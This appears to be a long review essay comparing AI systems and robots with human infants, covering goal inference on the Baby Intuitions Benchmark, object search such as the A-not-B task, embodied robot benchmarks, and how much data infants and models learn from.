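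| One action can serve another | A person pulls a cloth to get the toy lying on it | 12 |

In a 2005 study by Rechele Brooks and Andrew Meltzoff, an adult turned towards one of two toys with their own eyes either open or closed. Infants of 10 and 11 months followed the turn mainly when the adult's eyes were open, while 9-month-olds made no such distinction. When infants begin to point, they often do so just to share something interesting. In a 2004 study by Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues, 12-month-olds pointed on more trials when an adult responded by looking back and forth between them and the event with interest than when the adult attended only to the event or only to the infant.

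At 18 months, infants can copy what a person meant to do. In an experiment Meltzoff published in 1995, an adult tried to pull apart a toy dumbbell, but one hand kept slipping off. The infants pulled it apart themselves, although they had never seen anyone succeed. They did this far less often when a mechanical device made the same slipping movements.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues designed BIB as a test that infants and machines can both take. Its videos show a 10-by-10 grid from above, in which a simple shape, the agent, moves towards other shapes. None of the shapes has eyes or limbs. An episode starts with eight familiarisation videos in which the agent behaves consistently. A ninth video then shows an expected or unexpected outcome. Scoring uses matched pairs, as in the tests of object knowledge.

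| Task | Familiarisation | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Agent goes to the same one of two objects, always in about the same place | The objects swap places and the agent goes to its old favourite | The objects swap places and the agent goes to the other object |
| Multi-agent | Agent goes to the same object in varying places | A new agent goes to the other object | The original agent goes to the other object |
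| Inaccessible goal | Agent goes to the same object in varying places | Walls enclose the favourite and the agent goes to the other object | Both objects are within reach and the agent goes to the other one |
| Efficient action | Agent goes round a barrier to an object | The barrier is gone and the agent goes straight there | The barrier is gone and the agent still makes the detour |
| Instrumental action | Agent uses a key to remove a barrier, then goes to the object | Nothing blocks the object and the agent goes straight there | Nothing blocks the object and the agent still goes to the key |

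The efficiency task also includes an agent that makes needless detours from the start. A model should rate another detour by this agent as less surprising than a detour by a previously efficient agent.

This pairing penalises a model that only matches movements. In the preference task, the unexpected outcome repeats the familiar path and changes only the object at the end. A model that had learned "this agent goes to the top left" would therefore score well below 50% on these pairs.

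One of the three neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested did that, scoring 26%. The other two scored about 48%, mostly because they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. All three did well when the answer was the shortest path. They had trained on up to 28,000 episodes of simpler behaviour, including many in which an agent consistently chose one of two objects right beside it. They learned that task but could not apply what they had learned when the agent had to travel.

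### Eleven-month-olds and neural networks

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) gave the test to 11-month-olds over Zoom and asked caretakers to keep their eyes closed. The first experiment used two tasks and 26 infants. The second used six tasks (efficient and inefficient agents were now separate) and 58 infants, 32 of whom completed all six.

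As a group, the infants succeeded on two of the six tasks. In both experiments, they looked longer when an agent abandoned its favourite object and when an efficient agent made a needless detour. The other four tasks produced no reliable difference in looking time. The design of the tasks could plausibly explain some of these failures. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the expected outcome, and infants may have looked at it simply because it was new. In the key task, infants had never handled the key or seen one like it, whereas earlier studies had used familiar tools or let infants try the tools first.

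The same three kinds of network were then tested on the same videos, and none predicted that the agent would keep choosing its favourite object. On the efficient-agent task, the networks distinguished the two outcomes more sharply than the infants did.

Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants, unlike the networks, expect an agent that used to be inefficient to become efficient in a new setting. The evidence is thin, because the infants' looking times in that task did not differ reliably and the conclusion rests on the lack of a detectable difference from the efficient-agent task. Even the result for goals was borderline in the second experiment, with a p-value of 0.049 against the usual cut-off of 0.05, though it repeated the result of the first. The study is good evidence that three small networks lacked an expectation about goals that 11-month-olds have. Those networks are now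 old, and their results provide little evidence about what a robot built in 2026 could do.

### Later models

Scores on BIB rose over the next few years, but unevenly:

| Task | Best of the three 2021 networks | Video transformer, 2022 | IRENE, 2024 | Bayesian model, 2022 | 11-month-olds looked longer at the unexpected outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.3% | 80.8% | 48.5% | 99.7% | Yes |
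| Multi-agent | 50.3% | 49.2% | 74.9% | 99.2% | No |
| Inaccessible goal | 81.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 99.7% | No |
| Efficient action | 88.8% | 77.1% | 94.7% | 96.0% | Yes for the efficient agent, no for the inefficient one |
| Instrumental action | 79.9% | 84.7% | 71.5% | 98.5% | No |

Hein and Diepold presented the video transformer in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*. They found that it matched infants more closely than the earlier networks but tended to exploit quirks of the training data. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) presented IRENE in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*. They credit it with learning that preferences belong to individuals, since it scored 75% on the multi-agent task.

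That seems inconsistent with its score on the preference task, which was at chance. The fixed positions in that task may explain the low score. But Bortoletto and colleagues also tested a reduced version of IRENE, given only the relations between neighbouring things, and it scored 98% on the multi-agent task, 50% on preference and under 40% on finding efficient paths. A system that can't identify one agent's preference is unlikely to recognise that two agents have different preferences, so it may have passed the multi-agent task by reacting to the new agent.

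The Bayesian model is much better, for reasons that limit what it proves. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built in the assumption that agents have favourite objects and move towards them more or less efficiently. In their model, the probability that an agent in position *s* makes the move *a* is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

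where $Q(s,a)$ is minus the total cost of reaching the goal by starting with that move, and $\beta$ is the agent's efficiency. Suppose an agent has two possible moves, one that leads to the goal at a cost of 4 and another at a cost of 6. If $\beta$ is 1, it takes the cheaper route 88% of the time, and if $\beta$ is 0, it picks at random. After eight direct journeys, the model infers a high $\beta$. A detour then forces a large change in that estimate, and the size of the change contributes to the surprise score. The model treats preferences in a similar way, so a handful of choices is enough for it to identify a favourite.

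However, the model, like IRENE, received the positions of the agent and objects as data and did not have to find them in the video. A robot has to work out from its camera which things in a room are agents. The model also had the rules of the grid, including how keys work, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned its final scoring step on artificial episodes. Bortoletto and colleagues left the model out of their comparison partly because of that tuning.

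*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a similar benchmark of 3D animations with walls, ramps and bridges, tested how well such abilities transfer. A neural network trained on every type of trial put 90% of pairs in the right order, almost the same as a typical adult at 91%. When the researchers held back one type of trial at a time from training, the network's average on the missing types fell to 65%. It scored 5% on trials in which the surprising video showed an agent moving through a solid wall. A Bayesian model with built-in physics and planning stayed at 94%. The network's 90% therefore mostly reflected how closely the test resembled its training.

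There seem to be no published scores on BIB or AGENT for multimodal chatbots, which accept images as well as text. The nearest evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about gaze. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photographs of people looking at one of several objects on a table, sometimes with the head turned towards a different object. The models did much worse than humans, mainly because they relied on the direction of the head instead of the eyes, as infants do at first. *Eyes on VLM* (2026) reports that such models remain far behind specialised software at locating what a person is looking at, but come much closer on social questions, such as whether two people are looking at each other.

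Other recent tests are too far from infancy to help much. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, found that four models often misread intentions in pictures of bullying or cheating, but they used only 30 images, and no infant could take the test. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) puts developmental tasks into words for small language models, and lists among its limitations that some of the tasks may work better with pictures. The strongest chatbots of late 2026 could probably solve most BIB episodes from a written description, but whoever wrote the description would already have picked out the agent and its goal, which is a large part of what infants do.

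### What "as good as an infant" could mean

Even a full set of scores would not be enough to determine whether a model is as good as an infant. Gandhi and colleagues point out in an appendix that infant results are group averages, so nothing in them corresponds to a score of 100%. Anyone making the comparison has to choose a rule, and very poor systems would pass under some of the obvious rules.

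Psychologists credit infants with an expectation if the group's looking times differ by more than chance would explain. Scoring reliably above chance is far too easy a standard for a model, because a tester can run it on as many videos as they like. BIB has 1,000 pairs per task, so a model that passed 532 of them would be reliably above chance and would count as equal to an infant, despite being wrong 47% of the time.

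**The same pattern of results.** Stojnić and colleagues measured how far each network's responses were from the infants' across the six tasks:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}(m_k - b_k)^2}$$

Here $b_k$ is the infants' average looking time at the unexpected outcome in task *k*, in standard deviations from the average for that task, and $m_k$ is the model's surprise on the same scale. A lower score means a closer match. The three networks scored 0.297, 0.319 and 0.492. A hypothetical system that gave zero for everything scored 0.143, a closer match than any of them. The infants' average responses were small, so a system could do well under this rule without detecting anything in the videos. A model also scores better if it shares the infants' failures, which may have come from details of the videos. Bortoletto and colleagues report that IRENE generally agrees with infants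 on four tasks, but in three of those the infants showed no reliable preference for either outcome.

A tester could count the infants who looked longer at the unexpected outcome and require the model to pass the same percentage of pairs. Suppose that 30 of 48 infants looked longer, or about 63%. Some of the other 18 may have had the right expectation but been tired or distracted. A model doesn't get tired, so one that fails 37% of pairs probably lacks some of the understanding being tested. In Shu and colleagues' study, individual adults' ratings put 91% of pairs in the right order, while ratings averaged over a group got every pair right, which shows how much noise one observer can add.

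**A high fixed score**, such as 90%, would exclude the weak systems above but still admit a program written for one kind of video. On four of BIB's tasks, it would also require something that 11-month-olds have not shown they can do.

The most defensible rule is probably a high fixed score, such as 90%, with two restrictions. It should apply only to expectations that infants of the stated age have shown in more than one experiment, and the videos should be of a kind that the builder has not trained on or programmed for. For 11-month-olds and BIB, that leaves the preference task and the efficient-agent task. The video transformer would fail the preference task, on which it scored 81%. The Bayesian model would pass both, but it would need to do so again outside the grid it was built for. The 90% figure is a choice based loosely on what one adult achieves on AGENT, and infant data can't supply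 a better one. Passing would show that a model shares an expectation with infants, not that it understands people as well as an infant does.

### Taking part

BIB leaves out most of an infant's social life, because nobody in the videos responds to the viewer. In 1985 Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen had infants of about 2 months interact with their mothers over a live video link, then played the infants a recording of the mother from a few minutes earlier. Her face and voice were just as warm, but she was no longer responding to them, and the infants became distressed or turned away. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. A recording is still a good control for testing whether a robot takes turns, because a robot that behaves the same way with a recording as with a live partner is not responding to what its partner does.

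Infants also ask for help selectively. Louise Goupil and colleagues reported in 2016 that 20-month-olds who had to show where a toy was hidden turned to a parent more often if they had not seen it being hidden. They also learn from a caregiver's reactions. In a 1985 experiment by James Sorce and colleagues, 12-month-olds reached an apparent drop of about 30 centimetres, covered by a sheet of glass. Most of them crossed if their mother looked happy, and none did if she looked afraid.

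Roboticists have reproduced some of this behaviour in simple forms. In the late 1990s Brian Scassellati, in Rodney Brooks's group, programmed the humanoid robot Cog to nod or shake its head when a person did. Cog responded only to movement by something with a face, which usefully ruled out responses to other motion, such as an object being waved up and down. But the nod was a preprogrammed routine, and Cog could not copy actions it had not been programmed to perform.

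In 2003 Yukie Nagai and colleagues described a robot that learned to follow a person's gaze. The robot looked at the person's face, turned its camera, and strengthened the link between that view of the face and that turn whenever it found an object. Nobody told it whether it had found the right object. Over many trials, the wrong objects appeared in random directions, so their effects cancelled out, while the object the person was looking at was consistently in the direction of the gaze. A robot can therefore learn to follow a gaze without understanding that the other person sees something. Young infants might begin in the same way, which is one reason the trials with closed eyes are useful.

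In robotics today, "imitation learning" usually means training a controller on recorded demonstrations, often ones in which a person steered the robot's own arm. Shu and colleagues point out that reproducing an expert's behaviour is a different task from working out what a particular agent wants. A robot that has learned to fold towels from 500 demonstrations has not shown that it can watch a stranger fumble with a jar and tell what the stranger is trying to do.

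### Meeting a stranger

A test of this criterion should use a person the robot has not met and the builder has not coached. People who work with a robot every day learn where to stand and when to pause, usually without noticing. Parents make similar allowances for babies, but the partner is then responsible for part of the success. The stranger should also stay silent, because a robot with a language model could follow spoken instructions without understanding anything else about the person.

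The infant studies suggest five tasks, each with its own control. The toys should be new to the robot, and the tester should choose sides at random over many trials.

1. **Following a gaze (10 to 11 months).** The stranger turns to look at one of two toys, and the robot should look at the same one. It should do so much less often when the stranger's eyes are closed.
2. **Sharing attention (12 months).** Something interesting happens behind the stranger. The robot should draw attention to it, by pointing or otherwise, and try again if the stranger looks at the robot instead. It should stop once the stranger has seen it.
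3. **Learning a preference (18 months).** The stranger repeatedly chooses one toy over another as the toys change places, then holds out an empty hand. The robot should offer the chosen toy. When a second stranger holds out a hand, it should have no reason to favour that toy.
4. **Completing a failed action (18 months).** The stranger tries and fails to do something with an object. The robot should do what the stranger was trying to do, and should do it more often than when it receives the same object without having seen the attempt.
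5. **Asking for help (20 months).** The tester hides a toy, sometimes with the robot's view blocked. The robot should ask the stranger for help more often when it could not see. A robot that asks every time has only learned to ask.

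## Control of a body: reaching, moving and using objects

A robot that hands someone the wrong toy may have misunderstood what the person wanted, or it may have understood but been unable to grip the right toy. Psychologists have the same difficulty interpreting infants' mistakes, because infants' hands are clumsy for most of the first year. Tests of infant development therefore score thinking and movement on separate scales, though the separation is never complete.

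### What a developmental scale scores

The Bayley Scales of Infant and Toddler Development are among the most widely used of these tests. An examiner takes the child through short tasks with toys. According to *Beyond crying*, the protocol for a study of pain in infants, the current fourth edition covers ages 16 days to 42 months, and the examiner scores each item 0 if the skill is absent, 1 if it is emerging and 2 if the child has mastered it. The total is then converted to a score relative to other children of the same age. Earlier editions scored items only as pass or fail. *Does the Degree of Prematurity Relate to the Bayley-4 Scores* explains that the caregiver can help because a child may respond better to a parent than to an unfamiliar examiner.

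The items run from easy to hard. *Find the Hidden Object. Understanding Play in Psychological Assessments* (Fasulo, Shukla and Bennett, 2017) describes the rules of the third edition. A child starts at a point that depends on age, must pass three items in a row to go on, and stops after five zeros in a row. This saves time, because a child who passes the harder items can nearly always do the easier ones. The same rules would fail for a wheeled robot. It would score zero on rolling, sitting and crawling, and the examiner would stop before finding out how well it gets around a room. A test for robots could reasonably borrow the items, but not the totals or the age norms.

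Fasulo and colleagues studied an item that involves reaching but belongs to the cognitive scale. The child has to find a pink plastic bracelet under one of two pale yellow facecloths. At the easier level the child searches right after the examiner hides the bracelet, and at the harder level the examiner swaps the cloths first. Older versions used large cups, which the publishers replaced because children had trouble handling them. By the same reasoning, if a robot's gripper can't lift a facecloth, a tester can use a cup with a handle and still measure the same ability.

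In the study, Kevin, a 23-month-old with Down syndrome, failed twice at the harder level, then found the bracelet on both sides after the examiner showed him what to do. He had technically failed the item, but it had not been obvious to him from the cloths and bracelet that he was supposed to search. Other children in the project also failed for reasons that seemed unrelated to the ability being measured. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a child or robot lacks an ability, and a success that comes only after a demonstration is weaker evidence of the ability than a spontaneous one.

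### Searching for a toy that has moved

At 8 or 9 months, infants can usually get a toy from under a single cover but often fail when there are two possible hiding places, according to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*. Jean Piaget's A-not-B task tests this. *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior* describes the classic procedure, in which the infant watches an experimenter hide a toy in trough A, one of two lidded troughs in a box. After a short delay, the experimenter pushes the box within reach and the infant gets the toy. They do this six times. The experimenter then hides the toy in trough B, in full view, and many infants reach for A again.

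Infants typically make this error between about 8 and 12 months. *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* (Ramos, Pereira and Baptista, 2026) reports that 12-month-olds can cope with a delay of up to 10 seconds. By 18 months, children choose correctly among four places about 75% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the A-not-B error. Piaget thought that infants had an incomplete concept of an object. If so, the length of the delay shouldn't matter, but *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* cites an experiment in which 10-month-olds made more errors after a 5-second delay than after none. Adele Diamond thinks infants make the error because they have to remember B while suppressing a habit of reaching to A. Other researchers attribute it to the reaching itself. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*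 describes experiments in which infants made the error with no hidden object, and in which 2-year-olds made it when the reach was more demanding.

The A-not-B task may be easier for a robot than for an infant. Many robots run on a neural network that stays fixed while they work, so reaching to A six times forms no habit, and the B trial tests only memory for two places. A robot that passes has matched the 12-month-old's result but perhaps not the self-control behind it. Ramos and colleagues found 56 procedures in 53 papers, with up to five hiding places and sometimes no delay, so a builder who says that a robot passes the task has to say which version.

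### Pulling a cloth and stepping off a ledge

An infant who pulls a cloth to get the toy lying on it seems to be using one thing to obtain another. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use* traces how this behaviour develops. When shown a bright ball on a rigid handle, 6-month-olds point towards the ball and ignore the handle. Most 8- and 10-month-olds grasp the handle at once while looking at the ball. Learning to pull a string or a cloth takes a few weeks longer.

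Some of the early successes may be accidents. *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool* points out that any small tug moves the toy, which draws the infant's attention to it, and soon the toy is close enough to grab. The infants in that study did not really understand a rake as a tool until after about 18 months. A stricter test is to have the infant choose between strings, only one of which is attached to the toy. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* reports that young infants have great difficulty with this.

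By 12 months, the force of a pull can also show whether an infant has planned for the weight they expect. *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Anticipatorily Plan Their Actions According to Expected Object Weight* counted the pulls that were too weak to move a block, including only pulls in which the infant looked at the block beforehand and throughout. A robot trained on cloths could get a toy by accident, so a tester should sometimes put the toy beside the cloth instead of on it. If the robot still pulls the cloth, it has only learned to pull cloths.

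How infants walk around and over obstacles also reveals some thinking. New walkers will go straight over the edge of a steep slope or a high drop, and an experimenter has to catch them. After several months of ordinary walking, with no practice on such obstacles, infants slow down and shorten their steps before they reach the edge, because they have learned something about what their own bodies can do.

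In *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated two-legged robot called Cassie in the infant experiments, using slopes, drop-offs, gaps and bridges at 101 levels of difficulty, with 50 trials at each level. On most obstacles, Cassie placed its last foot closer to the edge as the difficulty increased, which suggests some planning. But it barely slowed down, from about 0.83 to 0.76 metres per second in one comparison. Its training had penalised any departure from a commanded speed, so this may reflect the reward more than the limits of what such a robot could learn.

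Cassie did best on each obstacle after 20,000 rounds of training on that obstacle alone. It did worse after 110,000 rounds spread over all four, an average of 27,500 each. Infants seem to benefit more from variety, since varied daily experience prepares them for new obstacles and drilling on one slope does not. Crowley and colleagues suggest that a larger network or longer training might have helped Cassie.

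These items differ in how much they can say about a robot. The ages in the table are approximate.

| Item | Age in months | What it can reveal in an infant | Use with a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches for a toy and grasps it | 4 to 6 | Judging where a thing is and guiding a hand to it | Transfers, if toys and positions are new |
| Rolls, sits, stands | 4 to 12 | Strength and balance | Depends mainly on the body's design |
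| Picks up a crumb with finger and thumb | 9 to 12 | Fine control of the fingers | Mostly tests the gripper |
| Finds a toy under one of two covers | 8 to 12 | Memory, and changing a plan | Transfers, with any cover the robot can lift |
| Pulls a cloth to get a toy | 8 to 12 | Using one thing to get another | Transfers, with the toy sometimes beside the cloth |
| Slows down before a steep slope | Several months after first steps | Knowing the limits of its own body | Transfers, if the slope suits the robot's size |
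| Stacks blocks | 18 to 24 | Precise placing, some planning | Weak evidence, since a fixed script can do it |

When it isn't clear whether the hardware caused a failure, a tester can have a person remotely control the same robot and attempt the same task. If the person succeeds using only the robot's cameras and motors, the hardware is good enough and the software caused the failure.

### Where the movement comes from

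When a robot arm lifts a cloth and picks up the toy underneath, the conclusions we can draw about the robot depend on how its builders control the arm.

The oldest method is a fixed script. An engineer who knows where a toy is records a series of positions, and the arm replays them. The robot doesn't have to locate the toy, so this can work even with the camera off.

Cassie's controller learned one skill by trial and error in simulation, and it can adjust to variations that resemble its training. A robot that learned to search under cloths this way would have a real but narrow skill.

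Many general-purpose robots now run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It typically learns by imitating many recorded demonstrations. A VLA can handle cloths and toys it has not seen before if they are similar enough to those in its training, but this does not show that it can remember anything. *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that most VLAs are built on the implicit assumption that the relevant objects are always in view. A VLA that works only from the current image can't tell which of two identical cloths covers a toy, so over many trials it can't choose the right cloth more than 50% of the time, however well it handles objects.

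A builder can also connect a large language model to the robot and let it call commands such as "drive forward 0.2 metres", which other software carries out by moving the motors. Companies including Figure and Google DeepMind combine the two approaches, using a language model to plan and a VLA to carry out the plan. If such a robot finds the toy, the decision to look under the left cloth may have come from the language model and the grasp from the VLA, so a tester has to test each separately to find out what it can do.

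### Language models at the controls

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested both arrangements by giving twelve language models, including several versions of Claude, control of various robot bodies. The arm tests used a simulated kitchen, with 40 tasks such as putting a plate on the stove and 200 trials per model. Under direct control, the model received camera images and force readings after each movement and replied with the next movement of the hand. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. Newer models often reached or touched the right object before failing.

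Small changes in the set-up had large effects. Mythos Preview's success on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could use a cursor that showed the object and distance at any point in the camera image. The language models also did far better when paired with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model whose suggested movements they could accept, edit or replace. But every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models overrode good suggestions.

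The researchers then added three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Some of the language models succeeded a few times, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. The test was small, with only 36 trials per model, but these successes are better evidence of general ability than the higher scores on the familiar tasks, because neither the VLA's training nor a script can explain them.

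The language models did worse at keeping track of where they were. None of them could guide a real four-legged robot once around an office corridor, even though separate software handled the walking. One run ended with the robot dragging a small trash can that Claude had seen and judged to be out of the way. On a simulated course with invisible walls that a robot can detect only by bumping into them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% and the newer Opus 4.7 scored 3%. An infant who has been crawling for a few months easily finds its way around furniture, so the models appear to lag behind infants here. The gap may be closing, as the models improved quickly between generations and stronger ones have come out since July.

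*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot with no arm, a small wheeled platform with a camera that had to fetch butter in an office. A language model chose each move. The benchmark splits the job into five parts, such as finding the package that probably contains the butter, and adds the whole job as a sixth task. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs, while people averaged 95%.

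The human scores came from three operators who drove the same robot through a web page without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance, so the hardware can't explain the gap between humans and models. The samples are small. Each model had five runs per task, or 30 in total, so Gemini's 40% is 12 successes. If the runs were independent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. That range is far below the human operators' success rate, but too wide to rank Gemini above Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 37%. All of these models are now more than a year old.

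The individual runs are at least as informative as the average. Claude scored 60% on planning a long route, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls and the robot drifted around the corner after repeated failures. This success is comparable to an infant's accidental cloth pull. In another run, Claude tentatively identified the right bag, but got lost while trying to take a closer look and gave up. No model detected that the person it was looking for had moved. In early testing, the robot drove down stairs until the researchers told the model that it was on wheels. Infants who have just learned to walk make a similar mistake at the edge of a drop.

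### Simulated infants

Some researchers avoid the hardware problem by simulating the infant's body. *MIMo* (Mattern, Schumacher, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual 18-month-old, also called MIMo, with five-fingered hands, two eyes, a sense of balance and skin that registers touch. It has no built-in behaviour, and researchers supply the learning software. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025) extends the body to every age from birth to 24 months and compares its growth with World Health Organization data. A learning program can therefore start with a newborn's proportions and weak neck.

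*BabyBench* (López, Marcel and colleagues, 2025) turns MIMo into a benchmark with more than 30 behaviours. All entrants use the same body, so differences in results come from the software. The first competition was announced for the 2025 ICDL, a conference on development and learning (BabyBench, 2025). Entrants were asked to teach MIMo to touch its own body and to look at its own hands. ICDL's *Awards and Challenges* (2025) names Lucas Yang, Daniela Corbetta and Lorenzo Jamone as the winners. *Baby Sophia* (2025) tackles the same two behaviours with rewards for curiosity.

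Infants do both within their first few months. Robots can already fold clothes, but they learn this from human demonstrations, whereas MIMo is supposed to discover its hands for itself. BabyBench is probably the closest thing to a shared test for claims that a robot develops like an infant, although success in it would still have to carry over to a physical robot.

### A rat's intelligence

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks current AI is nowhere near even this modest level. He has often said that machines lack the intelligence of a house cat. Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports his view, from mid-2026, that the most advanced systems understand the physical world less well than a rat. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun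 discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He thinks this is because almost none of them can predict what their actions will do. He wants to build systems around a world model, which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to do this, so he has a stake in the argument.

"Completely helpless" is too strong, since the cube-moving robot on CORDIS and the robots that planned with V-JEPA 2 succeeded in most of their attempts, by their builders' own figures. But each success rate applies to one task under conditions that the builder chose, and LeCun's comparison is about everything an animal copes with in a day.

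The office corridor and the invisible walls support LeCun's view on finding a way through an unfamiliar place, which rats do very well. They provide no evidence about picking things up and putting them where someone asked, and a rat would be a poor comparison for that anyway. It is also not clear that his remedy works yet. V-JEPA 2, which came from Meta while he was its chief AI scientist and follows his approach, did little better than chance on IntPhys 2. His rat comparison is best read as a complaint about narrowness, and that complaint seems fair.

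### Laundry and the toy under the cloth

A robot could be able to fold a basket of laundry, which no 24-month-old can do properly, but unable to find a toy that someone has hidden under one of two towels, which most 12-month-olds can do.

The robot passes on handling objects, where it is well above infant level. It still fails as a candidate for infant-level general intelligence, because that claim is about breadth, and skill at folding can't make up for failing at something infants do before their first birthday. Averaging the two scores would hide this failure.

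A robot that folds laundry can lift a towel, so its motor control doesn't explain a failure to find a toy hidden under one of two towels. It might not have realised that it was supposed to search, so the tester should tell it in words to find the toy. If it still picks the wrong towel half the time, the most likely explanation is that its controller works from the current image and keeps no record of where the toy was hidden. This failure should count against the claim of infant-level intelligence, even though the builders could fix it by adding a memory and might reasonably call it a missing part rather than a lack of intelligence. The claim is about the robot as it is, and the test should detect missing parts that every 12-month-old has.

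Roboticists have started to test for object permanence. *RoboMME* (2026) includes a group of tasks on it. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (October 2026) has a task in which a simulated robot sees which of three cups hides a ball and must touch that cup. This is easier than the version infants face, because the robot may act as soon as the ball disappears and its builders get 250 demonstrations to train it on.

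*Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (November 2026) describes a more demanding test on a real robot. An operator covers a block with a cup, then slides two cups to swap their positions. The paper compares several forms of memory. Three of them store past images in some form, and whenever the robot failed with one of these, it lifted the cup at the block's original location. In another task, a robot with a record of the full history went back to the first hiding place after the operator moved the block and hid it again. This looks very much like the A-not-B error, but the cause may be different, because a robot can make this mistake without any habit of reaching to A. In one trial, the robot waited through a 10-second pause, chose the correct cup and then failed to lift it. A tester who recorded only whether the robot got the block would have scored that trial the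 same as a wrong guess.

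## Learning from little experience, without a task set from outside

The learning reading of "infant-level" depends on whether the robot gained its abilities itself, from roughly as much experience as an infant has, and whether it goes on gaining new ones. An infant who can't find a hidden toy at 7 months usually can a couple of months later. If a robot fails the same task, its builders can add a memory so that the next version succeeds, but then the robot hasn't gained the ability itself.

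No standard test covers all of this, but a tester can measure four parts of it separately.

| Part | Measure | What infants do |
|---|---|---|
| How much experience a new skill takes | Trials to criterion: the number of attempts before the robot reaches a fixed success rate | At 10 to 11 months, they can pick up a simple pattern in speech from four examples |
| Whether it picks its own goals | Skills gained in free time with new toys, compared with a copy that moves at random | At 11 months, they experiment with toys that seem to have defied physics |
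| Whether it keeps old skills | Success after a delay, and after learning something else | At 3 months, they remember how to move a mobile for about a week |
| Whether a skill carries over | Success with new objects, compared with success on the practised ones | At 18 to 30 months, they can apply a rule about blocks to blocks they have never seen |

Measuring learning by trials to criterion requires a strict criterion. If a toy is under one of two cloths, a robot that guesses has about a 5% chance of finding it in at least 8 of 10 trials, and each further attempt gives it another chance to reach that score by luck. The tester should confirm any success on a fresh batch of trials.

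The count also leaves out whatever happened before the first trial. A robot may learn to open a jar in ten attempts because it has already practised on a million other containers. Builders tend to report only the ten attempts, so a tester also needs to ask for the total, including earlier practice.

### Hours awake and words heard

Newborns sleep for about 16 hours a day and one-year-olds for about 13, so an infant has been awake for roughly 3,500 hours by 12 months and 7,500 by 24 months. The cognitive scientist Michael Frank estimates that toddlers begin to produce recognisable sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words.

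| Learner | Experience |
|---|---|
| Infant at 12 months | About 3,500 waking hours |
| Infant at 24 months | About 7,500 waking hours |
| Toddler starting to form sentences | 10 to 30 million words heard |
| V-JEPA 2, a video model | More than 1.7 million hours of video |
| π0, a 2024 vision-language-action model | About 10,000 hours of recorded robot movement, on top of a model pretrained on images and text |
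| Llama 3, a 2024 language model | About 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) |

The gap between the amount of data children and AI models learn from is largest for language. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that the models get 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child. For Llama 3, the ratio is closer to a million. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need about 92,000 years.

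In August 2026, MIT Technology Review interviewed Frank and other researchers about why children need so much less. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, summarised the article and quoted Frank on training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on 30 million words: "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid."

The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, for two reasons. Most of a chatbot's training data covers things that no toddler knows, such as contract law and organic chemistry, so the ratio of the two totals doesn't show how much more data a chatbot needs to learn a toddler's English. Infants also take in much more than words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in at least as many bytes through the eyes as there are in the text that trains the largest language models. It is debatable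 how many of those bytes are useful, since the view of a ceiling, for example, barely changes from one second to the next. But the claim that infants learn from little data is well supported only for language.

The robot model π0 was trained on 10,000 hours of movement, only somewhat more than the time a 24-month-old has spent awake. The larger excess is in the images and text used to train the model π0 is built on. Whether those should count is discussed at the end of this section.

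### Models that learn from one child's recordings

A cleaner comparison is to give a model the same experience as a child and then test what it has learned. In the best-known attempt with head-camera video, published in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore occasionally between 6 and 25 months of age. The recordings contained about 250,000 words of speech, counting repeats.

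The model received single frames, each with a transcript of what someone was saying at the time. It converted the frame into one list of numbers and the words into another. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the words belonged together and less alike when they did not. If people often said "ball" while a ball was in view, the list for the word became similar to the lists for frames showing a ball.

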